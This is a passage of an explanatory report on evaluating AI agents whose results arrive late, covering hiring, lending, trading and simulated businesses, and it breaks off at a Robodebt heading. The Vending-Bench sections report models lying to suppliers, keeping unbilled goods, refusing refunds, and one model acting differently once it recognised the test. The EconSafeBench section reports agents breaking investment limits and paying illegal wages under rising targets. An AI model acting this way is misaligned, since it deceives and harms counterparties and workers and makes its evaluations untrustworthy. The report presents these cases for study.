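One month is also early to judge retention, even in an industry where up to 60% of staff leave each year. The August 2025 paper could not have reported four-month retention for anyone who started after mid-April. The trial's registration, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, lists an end date of May 2026, which left time for a longer follow-up. According to Benzell and Fradkin, the later version found that applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to stay for at least four months.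 That matches the increase in starts, so hires from the two groups again seem to have stayed for about as long. But only about 270 applicants in the human group, or about 2%, lasted 120 days, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the latest version of *Voice AI in Firms*, also report no decline in the productivity of hired workers. This is good news for the firm, but it doesn't show that AI interviews found better workers. The additional hires make up only about 15% of starters, so the average would hardly move if they were somewhat less productive. Benzell raises the possibility that an AI interviewer is worse at spotting the rare applicant who will later abuse customers. One such person in several hundred would barely change average productivity or retention, but could do a client serious harm.

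### How recruiting systems are usually tested

Few evaluations of recruiting systems follow people this far. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on AI in recruitment, with searches updated to September 2026. It sorts the evidence into levels, and success at one level does not establish success at the next. The lowest level is extracting a fact correctly from a CV. Above that are matching one person to one job, ranking a list, judging a whole case and completing a series of actions. The highest level is real outcomes such as performance and retention.

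Zhao and Wei compare eight systems or families of systems that find and rank candidates. The evidence they list covers ranking accuracy, clicks, uptake by recruiters and completed tasks, but none of it covers how well the people hired did their jobs or how long they stayed. One talent search engine raised the rate at which clicks led to further action by 17%. A 17-month evaluation of a Danish job site's recommender covered 41,390 jobs and measured adoption, engagement and whether recruiters completed their tasks. Zhao and Wei chose works to show the range of systems, so their review can't be used to calculate what share of the whole field leaves out these outcomes. They report that none of the 40 works establishes that an AI system can safely make the final employment decision alone.

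One likely reason is that clicks are plentiful and immediate, while successful hires are few and take time to identify. Even a good randomised trial may therefore stop before it is clear which hires succeed. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer for junior technical jobs. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes it. In one experiment, 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview, and randomisation determined whether the recruiter considering them saw the AI's report. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiters had seen it, then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. They passed 46% of those whose recruiters had seen the report and 29% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

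The managers' verdict is still an early measure, and Aka and colleagues did not observe retention or productivity after hiring. They did check applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months after a second experiment. Passing the AI interview hardly predicted getting a job, since 23% of those who passed but were not shortlisted reported a new one, against 21% of those who failed. Only 16% of those who never completed the interview did, so finishing it seems to have been a sign of wanting a job. Shortlisted candidates did much better, at 41%, though some of them may have been hired for the job in the experiment.

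### What a lender cannot see

Lenders usually treat a loan as in default once a payment is about 90 days late. Even after a bank has waited a year or two to see which loans default, a bad lending agent can look good because of selective labels, meaning that the bank sees outcomes only for the applicants who were accepted.

Suppose a bank tries out two agents on identical sets of 1,000 applicants. In each set, 910 applicants would repay a loan and 90 would default. The bank earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default.

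| | Lenient agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 800 | 400 |
| Defaults | 48 (6%) | 16 (4%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 158 | 526 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 794 | 458 |
| Profit | $184,000 | $128,000 |

The bank can see its loans, defaults and profit, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If it judges its agents by default rate, it will prefer the strict one, which makes the wrong decision more than half the time. Here the bank can identify the better agent by comparing profits, because it ran both. If it had used only the strict agent, it would have seen a low default rate and a respectable profit, with no sign that it was missing out on $56,000. A few rejected applicants may appeal or complain, but they are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

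Selective labels also distort what a new model learns from old records. Loan officers who meet applicants may approve some people with weak files because they seem reliable in person. Suppose 8% of these borrowers default, but 20% of the refused applicants with equally weak files would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's records will learn that a weak file means an 8% risk of default. If the bank then lets the model approve such applicants without an interview, losses will be far higher than predicted. A surrogate index fitted to the same records would underestimate the risk in the same way.

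An AI agent's lending decisions may be easier to evaluate than a person's in one respect. If the bank stores everything the agent read and heard, no unrecorded impression can explain why it approved one applicant and refused another. But an agent that applies a fixed rule may refuse every applicant of a certain kind, which leaves the bank with no outcomes for that group.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

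Some decision-makers accept nearly everyone, and their records show what happens to people whom stricter colleagues would have refused. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used this to test models in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their method, called contraction, works like this for a bank:

1. Find a lenient loan officer. This one approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 90 default.
2. Find a strict officer with similar applicants. This one approves 700 of 1,000, and 50 default.
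3. Let the model pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient officer's 900 loans, using only what was in the application.
4. Remove those 200 and count the defaults among the other 700.

If 60 of the 200 defaulted, 30 defaults remain. The model would have approved as many people as the strict officer with 20 fewer defaults, and the bank can work this out without guessing whether any refused applicant would have defaulted.

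The comparison is fair only if applicants reach the two officers more or less at random and the officers affect repayment only by saying yes or no. If the lenient officer offers smaller loans or phones borrowers who fall behind, that explains part of the difference in defaults. The method also doesn't test the model entirely alone, because the lenient officer had already refused 100 people, some of whom the model might have accepted. This matters less the closer the officer comes to approving everyone.

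In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to bail in New York City. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers estimated that judges who followed an algorithm's ranking could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Most of the crime in their data was failure to appear in court. The estimate depends partly on assuming that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records, and the researchers used differences in leniency between judges to check how much hidden information might undermine it.

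A bank that hands all its decisions to one agent can no longer get evidence by comparing lenient and strict officers. It can recreate the variation in leniency by running the agent with several cut-offs and randomly assigning one to each applicant.

### Accepting some applicants at random

A more direct approach is to approve a small random share of the applicants below the cut-off. Say that a bank has 10,000 applicants and its agent scores 7,000 of them above the cut-off. All 7,000 get loans, and 350 default. Of the 3,000 below the cut-off, the bank approves one in ten at random, and 60 of these 300 default. Each of them stands for ten people, so the estimated number of defaults if everyone had got a loan is

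350 / 1 + 60 / 0.10 = 950

In general, the analyst divides each observed default by the borrower's chance of approval and adds up the results, a method called inverse probability weighting. It needs no assumption about hidden information, because the 300 were picked at random. The bank must know each applicant's chance of approval, however, and that chance cannot be zero. Staff should also treat these borrowers like any others, which is easier if they don't know who got in by lottery.

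With the earlier profit figures, a loan is worth making if the risk of default is below 11%. The 300 loans to applicants below the cut-off give an estimated risk of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 25%, so the agent is right to refuse these people as a group. Learning this costs the bank about $120,000. Thirty loans would cost a tenth as much, but the interval would run from 6% to 34%, which is too wide to show whether the risk is above or below 11%. It is often cheaper to sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where the expected losses are smaller and a mistake in the agent's judgement is most likely to matter.

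Borrowers can be harmed too, since a default can ruin their credit record for years. An employer that hires people it expects to fail wastes their time as well as its own, and a judge could hardly release defendants by lottery. In hiring, a less harmful version is to randomly choose a few applicants whom an agent screened out and let them go on to the next interview. This shows whether later interviewers agree with the agent's screening, but not yet whether these applicants would have done the job well.

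### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders that do not want to make losing loans often use reject inference, which refers to methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest method fits a model to the approved loans and applies it to the refused applicants. This assumes that refused applicants carry the same risk as approved ones with similar files, but information missing from the files makes that doubtful.

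With the figures above, such a model would estimate an 8% risk for applicants with weak files, and lending to them would look profitable. An analyst who suspects that refused applicants are worse risks might double the estimate to 16%, which would make the lending look like a loss. The bank's own records can't show which multiplier is right, but a bank that finds its decision changes with the multiplier at least knows it needs better data.

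Outcomes for rejected applicants are sometimes available elsewhere. Someone refused by one bank may borrow from another, and a credit bureau will record whether they repay. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) similarly tracked job applicants, whether or not they were hired. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. Twelve months later, they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn and found 835 of those whose interviews had been scored. The AI tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job, who was employed and how senior they were.

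This avoids judging the scores only by people the employer hired, but it relies on other employers' choices instead. A person can get a senior job without being good at it. Most Fortune 100 companies use the platform that Avery and colleagues studied, so some applicants may have found work because another employer's copy of the AI tool also scored them highly. Selection also occurs before applicants are scored. Asking them to record an interview, with no interviewer present, reduced the share who continued by about 53% compared with asking for no interview. Many well-qualified people dropped out, so they have no interview score to check.

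Data on loans from other banks has the same limitation, because it covers only applicants whom another lender approved. It leaves out those whom every bank refused, who are probably the riskiest.

### Hires and loans that are too recent to judge

Even among the people an employer accepts, outcomes for the latest hires are still censored. Suppose an AI agent has helped to hire 100 people, and the employer wants to know what share stay for two months. In the first month, 10 leave. Another 30 have completed their first month but not their second, so the employer doesn't yet know whether they will stay through it. Of the remaining 60, 6 leave in the second month.

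The employer might count the 30 as retained, since none of them has left. Then 84 of 100 have stayed, or 84%. This is too high because the 30 have not yet been through the month in which some of them will probably leave. Dropping the 30 gives 54 of 70, or 77%, which is too low. Some of the 10 people who left in the first month probably joined at the same time as the recent starters, and this method keeps them in the count while removing their colleagues who stayed.

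The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each person for as long as they can be followed. It calculates the chance of getting through each period among the people still under observation and multiplies the results:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of people followed through a period, and d is the number who leave during it. In the first month 90 of 100 stay, and in the second month 54 of 60 stay, so the estimated share who stay through both months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

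The method assumes that the 30 recent starters will leave at the same rate as the people who joined before them. This may not hold with an AI agent, because a new version of the agent may have selected the recent starters. If they leave at twice the earlier rate, two-month retention will be 78%, and if all 30 leave, it will be 54%. An employer that has just updated its agent should probably estimate retention separately for each version, even though the newest will have very little follow-up.

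Growth makes the problem worse in lending. Suppose 1% of a lender's loans default in their first year and another 4% in their second. The lender made 1,000 loans two years ago, 2,000 a year ago and 4,000 this month. So far it has seen 50 defaults on the oldest loans and 20 on the next, or 70 out of 7,000. That gives a default rate of 1%, when the two-year rate is 5%. An AI agent that lets a lender expand quickly will therefore seem to have lowered the default rate even if its lending decisions are no better than earlier ones.

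Analysts also have to distinguish unknown outcomes from settled ones. A borrower who repays early drops out of the data but can no longer default. Treating that borrower's outcome as unknown would overstate the share of loans that end in default.

### When the late measure is biased

An employer that waits a year to learn how its hires are doing will often ask their managers. Zhao and Wei warn against treating human judgement as the truth, because assessors disagree, work from vague criteria and may repeat old prejudices. Avery and colleagues found several such problems among the recruiters they studied, whose scores varied with the time of day and were bunched together. The recruiters also let an applicant's first answer affect how they judged the later ones. Managers observe an employee for months rather than watching a few minutes of video, but they may well have similar habits.

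If managers rate a group of employees unfairly low, an agent that selects staff can raise its score by avoiding that group. Suppose two groups do equally good work, but managers rate 80% of one group as good and only 60% of the other. An agent scored on these ratings gets 70% if it hires equally from both groups and 80% if it hires only from the favoured one, though the work is no better. Following employees for longer would not correct this, and neither would a randomised trial, because it would accurately measure the agent's effect on ratings, not on the quality of work.

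Managers may also judge employees differently if they know how those employees were hired. The recruiters in the Philippines knew which applicants the AI agent had interviewed, and they gave those applicants higher scores than the ones they had interviewed themselves. The agent's interviews could have been better, or the recruiters could have been more critical of interviews they had conducted and remembered. An employer can reduce the risk of such bias by not telling managers which employees an agent selected and by checking ratings against records of the employees' work.

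Retention is harder to distort but doesn't separate good reasons for leaving from bad ones. In the Philippine study, about 59% of those who left in both groups did so by choice, mainly for another job, for study or for their family. Most of the others lost their jobs because they were often absent or failed performance checks. Fradkin doubts that the study had enough leavers to detect a difference in dismissals.

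The lender influences default rates, though they seem more objective. If an agent rates someone as risky and the bank charges them a higher interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely, and a default then seems to confirm the rating. A lender can also postpone a default by extending the loan or letting the borrower skip payments, which may help the borrower or only delay the loss. When the same agent approves loans and later decides which borrowers get extensions, it can affect the default rate that people use to judge its approvals. The bank should define default in advance, count extensions separately and keep the agent out of the counting.

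## Financial agents tested by backtest, simulation and live trading

An investor can look up what happened to every share they decided not to buy, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Price records also go back decades, so an evaluator can give a trading agent the prices and news from a day in 2015, let it choose what to buy, and look up the result straight away. Investors call this a backtest.

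### How a backtest can flatter a strategy

A backtest replays market history one trading day at a time. For each day, the program shows the agent what was known by then, fills its orders at recorded prices and subtracts trading costs. This can produce years of results within hours. Backtests usually assume that the agent's orders would not have changed the prices, which is reasonable for someone buying a few thousand dollars' worth of Apple shares but not for a large fund.

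*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three biases that make backtested strategies look better than they are.

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist or are still large. Wang (2026) gives an idea of its size in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. An investor who held equal amounts of 56 of today's large US companies throughout 2020 would have made 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but no one could have known in January 2020 which 56 companies to pick.

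Look-ahead bias means that the agent sees information from after the moment of its decision. Many backtests introduce it by matching news to prices by date. The US stock market closes at 16:00, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later, so an agent in such a backtest can read a 16:05 headline and trade at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang showed each headline only after its publication time and filled orders at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

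Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. Suppose a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Evaluators can check for look-ahead by altering future data. Wang's program replaces all prices and headlines after a cutoff day with random ones and checks whether anything the agent saw up to that day has changed. If it has, the agent was receiving information from the future. A leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the cutoff is a day when the agent makes a decision. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the cutoffs were decision days, but missed every one-day leak when they were fixed points in the 2026 data.

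### When the model has read about the test period

A backtest can limit the data it gives a language model by date, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. A model trained on text from 2023 may have learned that technology shares fell in 2022, even if the backtest gives it nothing dated after January of that year. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, low enough to be due to chance.

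One partial remedy is to disguise the data. Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled the prices. A model may still recognise a crash as steep as the one in March 2020, so it is safer to use only the months after its training data ends. But evaluators then have to wait for those months to pass, which gives up the main advantage of a backtest. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, so Wang had less than five months of clean history by the end of the test in November.

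### FINSABER and the trading agents of 2023 to 2025

Early papers on trading agents often reported that their agents beat the market. Li and colleagues list nine such systems. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, was tested on five stocks over six months. TradingAgents, which divides the work among several models, was tested on three stocks over three months. Only two versions of MarketSenseAI had been tested on as many as 100 stocks, and for two years at most.

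Li and colleagues built a framework called FINSABER to test such agents over two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since disappeared from the market. They first repeated the published test of FinMem on Tesla, from October 2022 to April 2023. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above that of cash by how much the return fluctuates:

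Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns

A higher ratio means more reward for the risk.

| Tesla, October 2022 to April 2023 | Sharpe ratio | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | 2.679 | 61.8% |
| FinMem re-run with GPT-4o-mini | 0.927 | 19.9% |
| FinMem re-run with GPT-4o | 0.404 | 5.3% |
| Buying Tesla shares and holding them | −0.342 | −20.5% |

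The re-runs still did much better than holding Tesla, but far worse than the original result. Some of the gap could be due to details the earlier papers left out, such as exact trading costs. On Microsoft, the re-runs had ratios of −0.554 and 0.792, compared with 0.974 for holding the shares.

The agents did worse in the longer tests. When a program picked stocks at random from the S&P 500 of the time, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.315, while FinMem averaged −0.253 and FinAgent, another trading agent, averaged 0.094. When the program picked stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned a higher annual return than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%) but had a lower Sharpe ratio. The models may have memorized data from some of these years in training, but that should have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they did badly.

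Li and colleagues then sorted the years by overall market performance, counting a year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The paper concludes that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. The evidence about falling markets is limited, because 2008 seems to be the only year in the 20 years of data that counts as falling by this definition. The drop in 2022 just missed the threshold.

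### Newer models and real money

FINSABER used models of the GPT-4o generation, which are more than two years old. Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the US market in 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. In the 2026 period, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while the S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%.

In 2022, however, all six lost less than the fund, unlike the older agents in FINSABER's falling years. This was mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. In 2020 they were cautious at the wrong time. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

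To separate skill from market movements, Wang fitted an equation of the form

agent's return − cash = α + β × (market return − cash) + error

with further terms for small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners. β is the agent's exposure to the market. An agent that keeps half its money in an index fund has a β of 0.5, so if the market beats cash by 12%, the agent gains 6% with no skill at all. α is what remains after subtracting everything that such exposures explain. In 91 runs, Wang found no α that was significantly different from zero. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

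The agents preferred companies with good news, yet they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. They were better at following instructions. After Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 might do better.

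Live trading avoids both leaked news and remembered history, because agents trade before the outcomes exist. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrency during 2026. The first group, based on the model Qwen3-235B, traded users' own money in 3,505 accounts for 21 days. The second traded mostly with pretend money at live prices from June to August. Neither group could predict which way prices would go, and the second lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

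The 3,505 accounts in the first group are weaker evidence than 3,505 independent tests would be, because they all traded the same 12 coins in the same three weeks. If those coins fell, most of the accounts would have lost money together.

### How many years it takes to see skill

Even a perfectly clean test takes a long time to distinguish skill from luck. Statisticians often use the t-statistic, which divides an average by its standard error, and treat a value of about 2 as evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation. If an agent beats cash by an average of μ a year, its returns have an annual standard deviation of σ, and the test lasts T years, then

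t ≈ μ / (σ / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Setting t to 2 and solving for time gives T = (2 / Sharpe ratio)². An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs about 4 years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. These times are optimistic because t varies by chance, so half of all agents with a true ratio of 0.5 would still have a t below 2 after 16 years. Measuring returns daily instead of yearly hardly helps, because the average return over the period depends only on the account's starting and ending values.

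The formula can also be used to check published claims. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio of 2.679 on Tesla covers about half a year, so t is roughly 2.679 × √0.5 ≈ 1.9. This result was the best of the four that Li and colleagues re-examined, and it still fell just short of the usual significance threshold. For a one-year test, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio extends about 2 in each direction. Wang measured the intervals of 26 runs and found a median width of 3.9, almost exactly what the formula implies.

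In a hypothetical example, Agent A beats cash by an average of 5% a year, Agent B has no skill and matches cash on average, and both have annual returns with a standard deviation of 10%. Agent A will do worse than cash in about 31% of years, and Agent B will beat cash by 5% or more in about 31% of years. If their results are independent, a firm that tries both for a year and keeps the one that earned more will keep Agent B 36% of the time.

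Luck also separates the returns of agents that make nearly the same predictions. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches and place a pretend $100 bet on each. The matches took place after the models were trained, so the training data could not have included the results. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, but their betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%. They bet in different ways, but with 104 equal bets at even odds, chance alone gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the returns are weak evidence of which model bets best. No model gave more accurate probabilities than the betting market.

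An evaluator can learn faster by scoring individual decisions. Wang compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the S&P 500 fund five trading days later. The average decision lost 0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, so any real skill over five days must have been very small. After 20 days, the shares the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the fund and those they had sold were 0.94% ahead, so the purchases had done barely better than the sales. But these are also early measures. If an agent buys shares in a company because of a factory that will open in two years, the share price after 20 days will probably not show whether the purchase was wise.

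### Agents that learn from luck

People often judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. An investment manager who fires Agent A after a bad year makes this mistake. An AI agent can make the same mistake about its own work, because many agents now write down lessons after each task and read them before the next.

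*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how a chance result affects such lessons. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent had to do a routine job, such as sending invoices, with one of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. In the most relevant case, a scripted agent picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool for the next run.

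One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that has worked in 270 of 300 runs, since it lowers the success rate only from 90% to 89.7%. But the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note alongside the same log and the same news of the failure.

The effect was 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken, so switching is not clearly a mistake. The effect was clear in Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models, reaching 35 points in one of them. Any effect on the three Claude and two GPT models was below 10 points. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect.

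Nakayashiki reduced the share of bad choices to 7.5% by telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound before writing the lesson. Using the same instructions after success and failure, and allowing the model to write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. The study covers one lesson read once, and the models named a tool but didn't run it. The mistake would probably be harder for a trading agent to avoid, because it has no log of 300 runs showing how good its strategy is.

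### A simulated year of business

A backtest works only if the agent's actions would not have changed the historical record. An agent that runs a shop affects what its suppliers and customers do, so testing it requires a simulator that models their responses. The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending machine. The authors' company, Andon Labs, has since released a second version.

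In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Deliveries can be late, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds.

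Early orders matter because the agent pays for its next order with the profits from its last one. If it spends $450 in the first week on snacks that sell slowly, it will have little money for cold drinks when the weather gets hot, and it will still owe the daily fee. The agent must also track goods that have not arrived. In the 2025 study, one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock products before they had been delivered, decided the business had failed and tried to contact the FBI about the fees.

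Models have improved a lot since then. The best average result in 2025 was $2,218, including the value of unsold stock. In the second version, which counts only money in the bank, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. It puts the model fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol at $104, so an evaluator can run the same year several times, which no one can do with a real business.

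The bank balance doesn't show how the agents made the money. All three newer models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. Each of these tactics raises the score, so a developer who trained agents on simulated profit could teach them to lie to suppliers, keep unbilled goods and refuse refunds.

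A simulator can only produce the late consequences that its designers thought to include. In the 2025 version, sales depend on price, season, weather and the choice of products, but not on how the agent treated earlier customers. In a real business, a customer who doesn't get a refund may complain to the card company or tell other people.

### Rules broken under rising targets

Another way to test for such behaviour is to score it directly. EconSafeBench, which Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, introduced, puts agents in five simulated jobs, including managing investments, setting wages and giving financial advice. It counts four kinds of violation:

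- breaking a numerical rule, such as a legal minimum wage or a limit on how much of a fund can go into one risky asset;
- deception, such as leaving a service fee out of an advertised price;
- discrimination, such as offering a woman a lower salary than an identically qualified man;
- using private information for a purpose that the client has not authorised.

Across 828 cases, the share of actions that were violations ranged among eight models from 8.5% (GLM-5) to 40.6% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024). Depending on the case, the pressure to break a rule comes from the user, another person in the simulation, or only a target the agent has to meet. All eight models refused every time users openly asked them to exceed an investment limit, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns.

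Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods and raised the target every ten periods. In the investment job, no model broke the limit in the first ten periods, so an evaluation that stopped there would have found no violations. Then the target rose above what an agent could earn within the rules, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. It stayed at zero in a comparison group whose target never changed. In the wage-setting job, the final target required a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage at least some of the time.

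EconSafeBench counts a breach as harm when the agent commits it, without working out whether the client later loses money or the underpaid worker falls behind on rent. The violation is an early measure, but its meaning is clear because paying below the legal minimum is wrong whatever happens afterwards. Ling and colleagues say they cared more about representing real regulations correctly than about reproducing real markets. Their results are good evidence that some agents break rules to meet impossible targets, but they don't show how often real employers set such targets or how much damage would follow.

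### When the simulator decides the answer

Simulators are best at exposing failures. If an agent forgets its orders or pays an illegal wage in a simple simulated world, there is little reason to trust it in a more complicated one. Simulators are much less reliable for predicting the size of an effect, because designers have to choose the numbers that connect actions to results. In the first Vending-Bench, for example, another language model, GPT-4o, made up each product's usual price, its usual sales, and how strongly its sales respond to price.

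Such a figure can even determine whether a price rise increases or reduces profit. If a drink costs the agent $1 and sells for $2, ten sales a day make a profit of $10. Suppose the agent raises the price by 20%, to $2.40. If each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1%, it will sell eight drinks a day and make $11.20. If each 1% rise reduces sales by 2%, it will sell six and make $8.40. Running the simulator cannot establish which figure is right for real customers.

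The same difficulty would be worse in a simulated hospital. To test an agent that arranges follow-up care, the designers would have to write a rule for how a missed phone call affects a patient's chance of returning to hospital. That effect is close to what the hospital wanted to find out, so the designers would need data from real patients, ideally from a randomised trial.

A model may also recognise the simulator. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 realised that it was in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper how the program calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and came 12th, although it is one of the strongest models available. Its score may therefore reflect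 how it behaves when it suspects a test more than how well it could run a shop.

Andon Labs has also given agents real businesses to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. According to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the 15 businesses made 12 sales between them and all lost money, about $2,700 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

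These losses don't prove that the simulated profits were wrong, because starting a business is a different task from stocking a vending machine. The customers were real this time, but 77 hours is too short to judge a new business. A company that pays for a website and advertising in its first week will usually lose money that week even if it later succeeds, so the agent that spends least will look best.

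## Administrative decisions whose errors surface through appeals and audits

A benefits office that wrongly refuses or accuses someone often learns of it only through an appeal, which may come months later or never. A trading agent's losses, by contrast, show up in share prices even if nobody complains. Automated systems in Michigan and Australia repeated the same kind of mistake thousands of times while people were winning appeals against it. Both systems applied fixed rules and predate agents based on language models, so they are evidence of how errors stay hidden, but not of how often today's agents make them.

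### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether past claimants had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. It would have looked very productive to anyone who judged it by the number of cases it closed.

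Many of the errors came from averaging earnings. The agency knew how much a worker had earned in a quarter but often not in which weeks, so it spread the total evenly. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Their $6,500 in earnings averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so they appear to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks for which they told the state they had earned nothing.

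Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. In April 2014, within seven months of the system's launch, appeal judge Winston Wheaton wrote that one finding of fraud "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Many other rulings from around that time referred to a problem with its data. But each ruling settled only one claimant's case, and the automatic decisions continued for another 15 months. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by April 2015. Other people missed their chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a second audit, which found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014.

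The state learned the error rate only by reviewing old cases. In December 2016, more than three years after MiDAS started, news came out that 93% of the fraud findings in a first review were wrong. The agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people, and some of those accused had faced criminal charges.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Errors were less common in these cases, but Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency still reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Not every reversal proves innocence, because 72% of them stemmed from averaged wages, and the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. After the reviews, the Michigan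 Talent Investment Agency said the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Robodebt

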